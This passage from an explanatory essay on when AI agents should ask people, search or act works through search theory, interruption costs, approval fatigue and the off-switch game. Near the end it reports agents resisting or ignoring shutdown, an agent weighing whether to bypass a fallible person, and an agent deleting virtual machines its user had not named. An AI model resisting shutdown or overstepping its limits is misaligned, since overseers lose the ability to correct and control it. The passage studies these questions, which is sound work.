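The other systems leave out more. On factual questions, REVOIR penalizes a message only if it exceeds a word limit, so short interruptions carry no penalty. In the kitchen, the penalty was 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference scored 1. SAGE-Agent penalizes only repeated questions about the same setting, and treats every wrong tool call as equally bad. Deng and colleagues' reward includes neither a penalty for asking nor the size of a possible loss, so it has the weakness of any rule based on information gain.

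REVOIR and Dong and colleagues' method also rely on a one-step rule, which should have stopped the agent in the animal game before its first question. With 100 equally likely animals, a yes-or-no question raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, so it is worth 0.01. Allowing "maybe" as a third answer raises the maximum value to 0.02, which is still less than a fee of 0.05. Yet seven good yes-or-no questions can tell all 100 animals apart, giving a near-certain gain of 1 for total fees of only 0.35.

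The agents did ask, apparently because they overestimated how much each answer would help. In the animal game described above, the value shown beside the first question, whether the animal was a mammal, is 0.26. GPT-4.1 named the right animal only 1% of the time without questions, so no single answer could have helped that much. At low fees, the overestimate made up for the short lookahead. At a fee of 0.20, the fees for seven questions add up to more than a correct answer is worth, and the agent did worse than one that never asked. Short lookahead cannot explain that loss, because it makes an agent ask too few questions. If overestimates are the cause, better calibration could make this agent do worse at low fees unless it also learned to look further ahead.

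## How many failed searches should come before a question

Each lookup in the table example returns some evidence, even if that evidence points to the wrong table. Other searches either settle the matter or find nothing. For example, the agent might look for a message in which the person named the old customer table. If it finds the message, it doesn't need to ask. If no such message exists, every search will fail, and the agent has to decide from those failures when to stop searching and ask.

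### Weitzman's rule for costly search

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a general problem of this kind. A searcher, whom he calls Pandora, faces a set of closed boxes. She knows the fee for opening each box and the probabilities of the rewards it may contain, and she can stop at any time and take the best reward she has found. Weitzman gives each box a reservation price z, the certain reward that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If opening takes no time, z solves

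opening fee = average excess of the box's reward over z, counting any shortfall as 0

Pandora should open the boxes in order of z, highest first, and stop when her best reward exceeds the z of every closed box. Each box's z depends only on that box, so she doesn't have to consider every possible sequence.

The best order for trying options isn't always from highest to lowest average value. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. The safe one costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The risky one costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. With interest at 10% per period, the safe technology alone is worth 55.5 and the risky one alone 19.7. But starting with the risky one has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with the safe one, because a success would make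 the safe technology unnecessary and the company can still develop it after a failure.

When an agent is looking for one answer, its reward for finding it is avoiding the question fee, K. If a place has a probability s of containing the answer and costs c to search, its reservation price is K − c/s. The agent should therefore search places in descending order of s/c, and ask once no remaining place has s × K above c. Suppose the fee is 6 and the agent can search a migration log (a 50% chance for a cost of 1), an email archive (40% for 2) or a chat history (10% for 1). It should search the log first, then the archive if the log doesn't have the answer. If neither does, it should ask without searching the chat history. This plan costs 3.8 on average.

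The rule assumes that the places are independent and that one search reveals everything in a place. Weitzman warned that the best strategy could be very complicated if Pandora learned about the other boxes by opening one. An agent that searches the same records several times with different keywords breaks both assumptions, because each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer.

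### The chance of success after repeated failures

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this situation. Let p be the probability that the answer is in the records, and let α be the probability that one search finds it if it is there. (α no longer stands for an error probability, and k below counts failures instead of the lead.) There are two ways for k searches in a row to fail. Either the answer is there and the agent missed it every time, which has probability p(1 − α)^k, or the answer isn't there, which has probability 1 − p. The belief that the answer is there is the first probability divided by the sum of both. The next search then succeeds with probability

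q(k) = α × p(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, q(k) is 0.30 before any search and falls to 0.21, 0.14, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02 after one to five failures. After the fifth failure, the agent's belief that the records contain the answer has dropped from 0.6 to about 0.04.

A failed search can make the next one more likely to succeed. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a letter that is in one of a desk's eight drawers with probability 0.8 and otherwise somewhere else. After a person opens seven drawers and finds nothing, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 0.80 to 0.33, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 0.10 to 0.33. Only 12 of the 61 students in the study got both directions right.

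The difference affects when to ask. If opening a drawer takes 1 unit of effort and a question takes 8, the first drawer saves only 0.8 units on average, so a one-step rule would ask at once. But opening up to eight drawers, and asking only if they all fail, takes 6.8 units on average. Because each failure improves the odds for the next drawer, the agent should open every drawer or none. With repeated searches of the same records, the odds get worse each time, so stopping partway can be best.

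Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, model an extreme case. A researcher has endless places to look, the cost of searching them rises without limit, and at most one holds the prize. They prove that if the search is worth starting, the researcher should never give up, only search less and less in each period. Their model discounts later rewards but has no penalty for waiting. With such a penalty, as when an agent is holding up someone's work, the search would have to stop eventually.

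In many real searches, the answer could be in any of several places, and the searcher could overlook it in each. Ross (1968) proved in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* that when finding the answer is worth the same everywhere, the searcher should either stop or search the place with the highest current α × p / c, which is the chance that a search there succeeds divided by its cost. Suppose the log has a 40% chance of holding the answer, the archive has a 30% chance, and a search of either has the same cost and a 50% chance of finding the answer if it is there. The agent should start with the log. If that search fails, the archive becomes the better place to search, because it now has a 37.5% chance of holding the answer, compared with 25% for the log.

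Ross's rule determines where to search but not when to stop. In one of his examples, adapted here to asking, a question costs 100 and each search costs 50. The answer has a 40% chance of being in one place, where a search is certain to find it, and a 60% chance of being in another, where each search has a 65% chance of finding it. Asking at once costs 100. Searching once before asking costs at least 110 on average, and searching up to twice costs at least 101, but searching up to three times costs 97.85, so an agent that looked only two searches ahead would ask too early.

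*Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* is even closer to an agent's situation because it adds a penalty for giving up and a location that nobody can search, which for an agent would be the person's mind. The best stopping rule is to look ahead by as many searches as there are searchable locations, but only if the penalty meets a certain condition.

### One limit before asking and another afterwards

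Wang and colleagues split the question fee into three parts: κ for interrupting the person, charged when the agent submits the question; η for the person's time, charged when they answer; and w for each period in which the task is unfinished. The person is available in each period with probability a, so an answer takes 1/a periods on average. For an agent with nothing else to do, the question fee is therefore κ + η + w/a. Each search takes one period and has a fee of c.

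The agent may keep searching after it asks, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. By then it has already incurred κ, so a successful search saves only η and the expected wait. When the person is away, another search is worthwhile if

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

This is a one-step rule, but it gives the best policy here because each failure lowers the chance that the next search will succeed. So if one more search isn't worthwhile, a longer series isn't either.

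A successful search would also save κ, but searching first delays the question by a period, so the agent has to weigh the saving against the delay before asking. In the paper's example, w and η are 1, a is 0.5, c is 0.1, and, as before, p is 0.6 and α is 0.5. The last column below gives the highest submission fee at which the agent should stop searching and ask.

| Failed searches | Chance that the next search succeeds | Expected saving from it while a question is pending | Ask now if κ is at most |
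|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 3.06 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 5.96 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 11.72 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 23.00 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 46.13 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 93.07 |

The agent should ask at once if the submission fee is 1.5, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. With a fee of 3, asking at once costs 5.48 on average, while searching once and asking if that fails costs 5.06. After one failure, asking costs 5.66 and searching once more before asking costs 5.67, so the agent should ask.

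Once a question is pending, the agent stops searching after five failures, whatever the submission fee was, because the fifth search still saves 0.13 on average for a cost of 0.1 and the sixth would save only 0.07. The number of failures before asking does depend on the fee, so it can be lower or higher than five. With a fee of 1.5, the agent asks immediately, continues to search while the person is away, and withdraws about one question in five. With a fee of 60, it searches six times before asking and then waits without searching further.

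Each value in the last column is roughly double the one above it, because each failure roughly halves the chance of success. A developer who misjudges the burden of an interruption by a factor of two will therefore make the agent ask only about one search too early or too late.

### Asking early because there is other work to do

In the cases so far, the agent could only search or wait, but often it can do part of the task without the missing answer. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent buying supplies doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time but can still calculate what each supplier would charge.

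It might seem that an agent with other work can afford to put off its question. Wang and colleagues show that the opposite can be true. In their example, one search is enough to find the answer if it is in the records (α is 1), p is 0.5 and κ is 1, with the other costs as before. Their formulas give the first and last rows of this table, and the same costs give the middle two:

| Situation | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once |
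|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of work, and the agent must pause while it waits | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| One period of work, and the agent can do it while it waits, but cannot search | 3.60 | 4.00 |
| One period of work, and the agent can work, search and withdraw the question | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work should search first, and the person then has to answer half the time. If the agent has a period of work left and is free to do anything while it waits, it should ask at once, because a search takes up time it could spend working and the person's answer doesn't. If the person is available, the agent works while they answer, and the task is finished in one period. If not, the agent searches, and it withdraws the question if the search succeeds. The person then answers 75% of the time instead of half. This switch from searching first to asking first happens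 when p is between 0.42 and 0.525.

Withdrawal also increases the person's workload in this example, although it seems meant to reduce it. Without withdrawal, the agent should search first, and the person answers half the time. With it, the agent asks at once, and the person answers 75% of the time. Total cost still falls from 3.60 to 3.55, because faster completion saves 0.75 and fewer searches save 0.05, while submission fees rise by 0.50 and answer fees by 0.25. Withdrawal has this effect when p is between 0.367 and 0.525.

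A saving of 0.05 is small for a 50% increase in the number of answers. If each answer cost the person more than 1.2 instead of 1, searching first would again be better. Being able to work while waiting saves far more here, cutting the cost of the best plan from 4.10 to 3.60.

Both effects also appear when the agent can search repeatedly. Wang and colleagues varied p, a, α and the amount of work, but kept the costs fixed. One more unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of cases. Withdrawal lowered the total cost in every case, by 1.9% to 6.6% on average. In 19% to 40% of cases, it also raised the number of answers. They conclude that asking few questions does not by itself show that an agent is good.

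Some current software, such as Anthropic's question tool, doesn't let the agent work or search while it waits for an answer. *Nexus* (2026) describes a system in which an agent can retrieve past records while its question is pending, but must still wait for approval before any action that requires consent. Questions expire after a set time, and an expired or cancelled question does not count as approval.

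### If the assumptions fail

Wang and colleagues assume that the agent knows p, α and a. In the example with the two limits, an agent that put p at 0.9 instead of 0.6 would stop after seven failures instead of five once its question was pending, which adds at most 0.2 to the cost. An agent that put p at 0.1 would stop after one failure and forgo an expected saving of 0.34. When search costs are this low, underestimating p does more harm than overestimating it. In the paper's tests, where four agents shared one person, wrong estimates left the average cost at most 0.74% above the optimum, but individual cases were as much as 10% above it.

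An agent could also learn these probabilities as it searches. Assaf and Zamir (1985) proved in *Optimal Sequential Search* that when there is one object to find, searching the most promising place first is still best even if the location probabilities are uncertain. Adam (1999) showed in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* that reservation prices still give the best policy for a large class of learning rules.

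The model also assumes that the person's answers are always correct. If 2% of them are wrong and each error causes a loss of 100, each answer adds an expected loss of 2. Finding the correct answer in the records then saves 5 instead of 3, and an agent with a pending question should stop after six failed searches instead of five.

It matters more whether the agent can recognise a successful search. Suppose each search that misses the real answer has a 5% chance of finding an outdated document that looks just like it. An apparent answer found on the first search is then right 90% of the time, but one found on the fifth is right only 47% of the time, because after four failures the real answer probably isn't there. The agent should therefore treat an apparent answer found after many failures only as evidence, and weigh it with a likelihood ratio as it did for the two tables.

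Wang and colleagues had agents built on GPT-6.1 Sol read the results of 367 searches. Each result was a packet of six documents that included drafts, superseded versions and requirements for other purchases. The agents recognised all 91 packets that contained the real requirement and rejected the other 276. But the prompt told them exactly which kind of document counted, and company records rarely come with such a rule. Wang and colleagues note that the result doesn't test the assumption in general.

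The model also doesn't let the agent act on a guess. If it could, giving up on the search would cost the question fee or the expected loss from guessing, whichever was lower. *Optimal Whereabouts Search* studies a searcher who has a limited budget and may guess after an unsuccessful search. Under the best plan, the searcher never looks in the place they would guess, since a find there would only confirm the guess. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, found that both the order of search and the stopping rule can change if the searcher may take a box without opening it.

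Finally, the model treats the person's availability in each period as independent of the last. People are often away for hours and then present for a while, so an agent that has waited several periods should expect a longer wait than 1/a. If the expected wait were ten periods instead of two, an agent with a pending question should search until seven attempts had failed. Wang and colleagues add that agents should have their questions ready when the person returns, because someone who has just become available will probably stay long enough to answer several.

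## What a question costs the person who answers

For one agent with no other work, Wang and colleagues' question fee covers the interruption, the time the person spends answering, and the delay before the reply. When several agents share one person, each question also delays the others. Suppose two agents are waiting for answers and have no other work. Each period of delay costs 4 for one task and 1 for the other, and the person is available in half of all periods. If the person answers the urgent question first, the other waits two more periods on average, which adds 2 to the cost of asking.

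The cost of waiting for an answer is fairly easy to estimate, because someone usually knows how much money a late order or an idle server loses. It is harder to put a dollar figure on interrupting the person who answers, and experiments disagree about how interruptions affect people.

### What interruptions do to people

In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) tested whether the timing of an interruption matters. Sixteen people edited documents, summarised short film clips and looked up publications on the web. During most tasks, a full-screen window appeared with a paragraph of news, and they had to choose a title for it. To decide when to interrupt, the researchers had first asked 25 other people to divide recordings of the tasks into steps. They predicted that the best moments would fall between steps that most viewers recognised, such as just after a correction, and the worst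 in the middle of a step.

Annoyance was 56% higher and frustration 49% higher when people were interrupted at the worst moments rather than the best. (The paper's introduction calls the annoyance figure a 56% reduction, which would be a larger difference.) Annoyance at the best moments did not differ significantly from annoyance with no interruption, though a study of sixteen people could easily miss a small effect. Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took. The film task probably exaggerated the harm of bad timing, because the window covered the clip while it was playing.

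In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager with an inbox to clear. In two of three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes with a question. The times below exclude the interruptions, and the ratings run from 1 to 20.

| Condition | Minutes on the emails | Stress | Frustration | Effort |
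|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 22.8 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| Questions on the same topic | 20.3 | 9.5 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| Questions on other topics | 20.6 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 11.5 |

In one experiment, people worked faster when interrupted and made no more errors, although they wrote slightly shorter emails and found the work more stressful. A fee based only on lost working time would have been negative, excluding the time spent on the questions. Questions about the task in hand were no less disruptive than unrelated ones, so an agent cannot assume that a relevant question will disrupt people less. Each round lasted only about 20 minutes, which is too short to show whether people could keep up the faster pace. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper that Robert F. Marsh co-wrote, instead reports that interruptions lengthened task times and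 had no effect on stress.

Recovery from an interruption may take much longer in demanding work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research that gives recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for developers fixing bugs and 30 to 60 minutes for those working on architecture or security. It also cites a study of 65 people in which 90% preferred a coding assistant that took account of what they were doing, compared with 47% for one that was always present. If these figures are roughly right, a fixed penalty per question is a poor approximation, because the same question could take up several times as much of a developer's time in the middle of a design problem as between two small repairs.

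### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, made the user's attention a factor in choosing what a program should do. His example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

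Each option has one value if the user wants the appointment and another if they don't, so its expected value is a straight line when plotted against the probability that they want it. The lines usually cross to give two thresholds at which the best option changes. Suppose doing nothing loses 10 if the user wants the appointment, opening the calendar loses 10 if they don't, and asking loses 2 if they do and 3 if they don't. The program should then do nothing below a probability of 0.27, ask between 0.27 and 0.78, and open the calendar above 0.78.

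If the user is concentrating on something else, so that an unwanted question loses 5 and an unwanted calendar loses 20, the thresholds rise to 0.38 for asking and 0.88 for acting. Chow's rule has no lower threshold because it assumes that somebody has already requested the work, whereas a LookOut user might not want anything done.

Horvitz also treated timing as a separate choice. He found that people took longer to be ready for scheduling help when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with long messages. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a time that depended on how likely the user was to want the service.

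### When no reply comes

If a person doesn't answer in time, the agent has to decide whether to keep waiting. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes this problem in Electric Elves, a set of software assistants that served the researchers' own group. Among other jobs, each assistant told colleagues whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time.

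In the first version, an assistant that had handed a decision to its user waited indefinitely, while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

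Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with planned sequences of transfers. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has control for five minutes and then the agent decides. A sequence can also include a step that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting. The value of a sequence depends on how good each party's decision would be, how likely a reply is at each moment, and how much the delay harms the team.

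Suppose an assistant's own guess has an expected loss of 20, the user's answer would be right, and there is a 10% chance of a reply in any minute. Waiting another minute then reduces the expected loss from guessing by 2, so the assistant should keep waiting while a minute's delay does less than 2 in harm. For example, it might wait until a six-person meeting starts, because delay does almost no harm before then but wastes six people's time afterward. If the harm per minute and the chance of a reply never changed, a time limit would be pointless, because the assistant should either decide at once or wait until the user replies.

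Postponing the meeting can be better than either. Suppose a 15-minute delay loses 5 but reduces the loss from waiting to 0.1 a minute, and the user replies within those 15 minutes with probability 0.79. The expected loss is then 9.9 instead of 20: 5 for postponing, 0.8 for waiting and 4.1 for the cases in which the assistant still has to guess.

The revised system ran around the clock for several months and made many thousands of these decisions. The researchers judged the decisions sensible, but they had also designed the system and were its users. Some users always wanted to make certain decisions themselves, so the researchers added constraints that the planner could not override.

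### Several agents and one person

How often agents compete for one person's attention depends on how many that person runs at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, counted overlapping runs of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, in one week of June 2026. About 64% of users with personal accounts and 67% of those with business accounts never had two agents running at the same time. Among OpenAI's staff, only 10.7% never did, and 28.6% had at least five running at once at some point. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of Codex, so they are far from typical, but they may indicate where other workplaces are heading. The study counted only agents running at the same time, so it does not show how many were waiting for the same person to answer a question.

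Wang and colleagues prove that when several questions are waiting, no score based on a question's urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer itself always identifies the best one for the person to answer next. In their example, the person is always available but answers only one question per period. While the person answers one agent, the others can search, and one search shows whether the records contain an answer. Each search costs 0.01 and each question costs 0.10 in fees.

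| Task | Cost per period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

Suppose only A and B are waiting, and the person answers one while the other's agent searches. In either order, the first period costs 5 for delay, 0.10 for the question and 0.01 for the search, or 5.11. If the person answers A first, there is a 90% chance that B's search fails and B needs an answer in the next period, which costs another 1.10. The expected total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.10 = 6.10. If the person answers B first, there is a 25% chance that A's search fails and A needs an answer in the next period, which costs another 4.10. The expected total is then 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.10 = 6.135, so the person should answer A first.

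Adding C raises the cost of the first period to 5.61 and creates a queue behind whichever of the others still needs the person:

| Answered first | Cost if the search succeeds and only C is left | Cost if the search fails and two tasks are left | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, while B's agent searches | 0.60 (10% chance) | 2.20 (90% chance) | 7.65 |
| B, while A's agent searches | 0.60 (75% chance) | 5.20 (25% chance) | 7.36 |

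B should now go first. (Answering C first costs 7.86.) Nothing about A or B has changed, but only the person can settle C. If A goes first, C waits behind B 90% of the time, whereas if B goes first, C waits behind A only 25% of the time. Scoring each task separately can't produce both orders, because A would have to rank above B in one case and below it in the other.

### Pricing the tasks in pairs

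An exact solution has to consider every combination of the tasks' states, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy solves only the problems with one task or two. For each pair, it calculates

price of sharing = cost of both tasks with one person − cost of each task with its own person

The policy then estimates the future cost of the whole set by adding the single-task costs and a cost adjustment for each pair. In each period, it picks the available plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost. The estimate is exact when at most two tasks still lack an answer. In the example above, answering one question leaves at most two such tasks, so the policy correctly puts B first.

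The researchers tested the policy on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, for which they could also compute the optimum:

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Largest cost above the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same method without the prices of sharing | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% |
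| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 331% |

The pairwise policy cost 18% to 31% less on average than the three simple rules. Most of that advantage comes from weighing searches against questions properly for each task, since the version that ignores sharing is nearly as good. The prices matter more in larger groups. In a separate set of simulations, they reduced costs by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48, mainly by making agents search more and ask less. Their benefit also depends on a good estimate of the person's availability. When the researchers set that estimate 0.2 too low, the version without prices did slightly better.

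In the case study with GPT-6.1 Sol, each agent had to choose a supplier without knowing the latest acceptable delivery date, and a script played the person. With four agents, expensive searches and a person available a quarter of the time, the pairwise policy cost an average of 11.2% less than the version without prices. The model had predicted a similar average of 9.4%, but savings varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. When searches were expensive but the person was always available, the two versions had identical costs. This kind of coordination is therefore worth building for someone who oversees many agents and is often away, but it makes little difference for someone who answers promptly.

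### Answers that may be wrong

The two-table example has so far assumed that the person always names the right table, but people misremember, misread questions and confuse similar names. Suppose the person is right 95% of the time, whichever table they meant. Their answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, only slightly more than the 16 from two lookups that agree.

If the agent asks at even odds and follows the answer, its expected loss is 11, with 6 from the question and 5 from errors. Searching without asking has an expected loss of 6.38. Checking the answer with more lookups would reduce the 5 to about 3.2, but the total would still be 9.2. Having the answer reduces expected loss by about 3.2 at even odds and at a lead of 1, and by less at higher leads, so it never offsets the 6 added by asking. For the answer to offset that 6 at even odds, the person would have to be right at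 least 99.6% of the time.

This result depends on having useful records to search. If lookups revealed nothing about what the person meant, the agent could only guess or ask. At even odds, guessing would have an expected loss of 50, compared with 11 for asking. The agent should then ask whenever its belief in the more likely table is below 0.89, or below 0.94 if the person is never wrong.

Measurements of permission requests suggest that people can be far less reliable than 95%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of participants approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions that appeared in permission prompts (96 of 238). Even if they approved every legitimate action, an approval would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5 (1 / 0.403), making it weaker evidence than a single lookup. However, permission prompts encourage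 approval, and people may do better when asked to choose between two named tables.

### When approval becomes a habit

People may also become less careful as requests accumulate. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Among 400 people who had each done at least ten reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review between the first and last tenth of reviewers' experience. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

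Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. The agents received updates during the period, so their code may have improved and deserved more approvals. The researchers point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But reviewers also have less to say about code that needs no changes, so this is weaker evidence for habit than it seems.

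People may also stop reading requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without prompts, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. Because the reports cover only failures, they do not show how often the same habits do no harm. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, each named approval fatigue as a core weakness.

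An agent that learns from past approvals can misread them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. If a tired user would approve anything, an approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the agent should learn nothing from it.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer whose attention runs out. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, its capacity, and then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent all 125 actions, and 42% got through when it was sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows how the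 harm would arise but not how large it is for real people.

The same assumption changes the fee for a question. Suppose an agent asks every question at a belief of 0.8, with no useful records to search, so that a correct answer saves 20 and the fee is 6. Suppose also that each question a person receives in a day makes all of that day's answers 0.2 percentage points less accurate. With n questions, each one gains 14 − 0.2n after the fee, so the day's total gain is n × (14 − 0.2n), which peaks at 245 with 35 questions. A 36th question would gain 6.8 by itself but reduce the gain from each of the other 35 by 0.2, a loss of 7. An agent that counted only the gain from each new question would ask 70, which would bring the day's total gain to 0. Raising the fee from 6 to 13, to cover the harm to the other answers, would stop it at 35.

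## Irreversible errors and mistaken models

An agent can guess when its errors are easy to undo, but it should be much surer before it risks a permanent loss. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step limits which corrections are still possible, so the loss it causes includes everything that follows from it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agents cancelled first and only then found that no suitable seat existed. If there is a 30% chance of this and being stranded is a loss of 100, cancelling first has an expected loss of 30, which the agents could have avoided by looking up seats first, at a loss of 1.

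Sometimes the agent can replace an irreversible action with a reversible one. In the table example, deleting the favoured table with a lead of 2 has an expected loss of 5.88. The agent could instead rename the table and delete it a week later if nobody complains. Suppose this adds a fixed loss of 1, and people notice a mistake 90% of the time, which reduces the loss from the mistake from 100 to 10. The expected loss is then 1 + 0.059 × 19 = 2.12, which is also less than the 3.44 for another lookup.

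### The off-switch game

When an action has no reversible version, the agent can let a person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that aims to do what is best for a person but does not know the value to that person, U, of an action it is considering. The agent can act without consulting the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or escalate by announcing the action and waiting for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

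A person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth max(U, 0). The central result is

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over the agent's belief about U. To prove it, note that max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, whatever U turns out to be. Its average is therefore at least E[U], the value of acting, and at least 0, the value of halting, so it is at least the larger of the two. If U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this is the same reasoning that shows free information never has a negative value.

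Suppose an action is worth +40 with probability 0.8 and −100 with probability 0.2. Acting has an expected value of 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 12, and halting is worth 0. If the agent escalates to a well-informed person, that person approves the action only when it is good, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 40 = 32. Subtracting a penalty of 6 for escalating leaves 26.

The advantage of asking shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If they decide wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, their decision is worth 32 − 52e before the fee. At a fee of 6, the agent should act without them once e exceeds 0.27. If the person approves everything out of habit, escalating is worth 6, which is the 12 from acting without asking minus the fee.

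It also shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. These are the values before the fee:

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Halt | Person decides, never wrong | Person decides, wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −30 | 0 | 20 | 16.5 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 0 | 32 | 29.4 |
| 0.94 | 31.6 | 0 | 37.6 | 35.4 |
| 0.99 | 38.6 | 0 | 39.6 | 37.6 |

When the agent is 94% confident that an action is good, a perfect decision is worth 6 more than acting, which is Chow's threshold again. At 99% confidence, the agent should bypass a person who is wrong 5% of the time, even if consulting them is free, because they would lose more by stopping good actions than they would save by catching bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off.

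They also derive a formula for an agent whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² × average responsiveness − |μ| × probability of a correction

Responsiveness is how much the chance of approval rises as U rises. The second term is the agent's expected loss if the person overruled it at random. The agent therefore does better to wait when it is uncertain and the person's choices follow what is good for them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

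Information that only the agent has can also weaken the case for waiting. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that such information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist being switched off. For instance, an agent that has found a backup may know that a deletion is safe, while a person who has not seen the backup would forbid it. The obvious remedy is for the agent to tell the person what it found, if it can do so in a way they can check.

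### An agent that is sure and wrong

The inequality guarantees a benefit only when the benefit is calculated from the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose an action has a 20% chance of being bad, but the agent estimates 0.1%. The agent then values the person's decision at only 0.1 more than acting, which is less than the fee of 6, so it does not ask.

The agent may carry on even if the person objects unprompted. Suppose people object to 95% of bad actions and 5% of good ones, so an objection has a likelihood ratio of 19. An agent that initially put the chance of harm at 20% should raise its estimate to 83% and stop. The agent that started at 0.1% raises its estimate to only 1.9%, still values the action at 37, and concludes that the objection is probably mistaken. If its initial estimate had been exactly 0, no objection could change that estimate.

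In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) builds a game around this kind of failure. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's game, an AI system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person knows what the risky action is worth and tells the system which action to take. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the system's reward function makes the −50 look like +54, so the system takes the risky action whatever it is told. The person loses 50 in half of those cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average payoff. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative even if the person always gives the right order.

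An off switch that the system can choose to ignore does not help, because the faulty system's model gives it no reason to obey. If the designers hard-code obedience instead, the person can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the system does something else. The payoff with hard-coded obedience is 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9.

Hard-coding has weaknesses too. The faulty system avoids the switch if it can reach its goal another way. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working system shut itself down. A reward that exactly makes up for what the system would lose by shutting down is more promising, but Carey shows that the system will then avoid the switch for even a tiny gain.

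Carey's sign error is an extreme case that shows what can go wrong but not how often. A milder error can do damage even when the agent is not trying to resist shutdown. The agent that deleted three virtual machines its user had not named did not have to override anyone; it only had to be confident enough to act without asking.

### Fully updated deference

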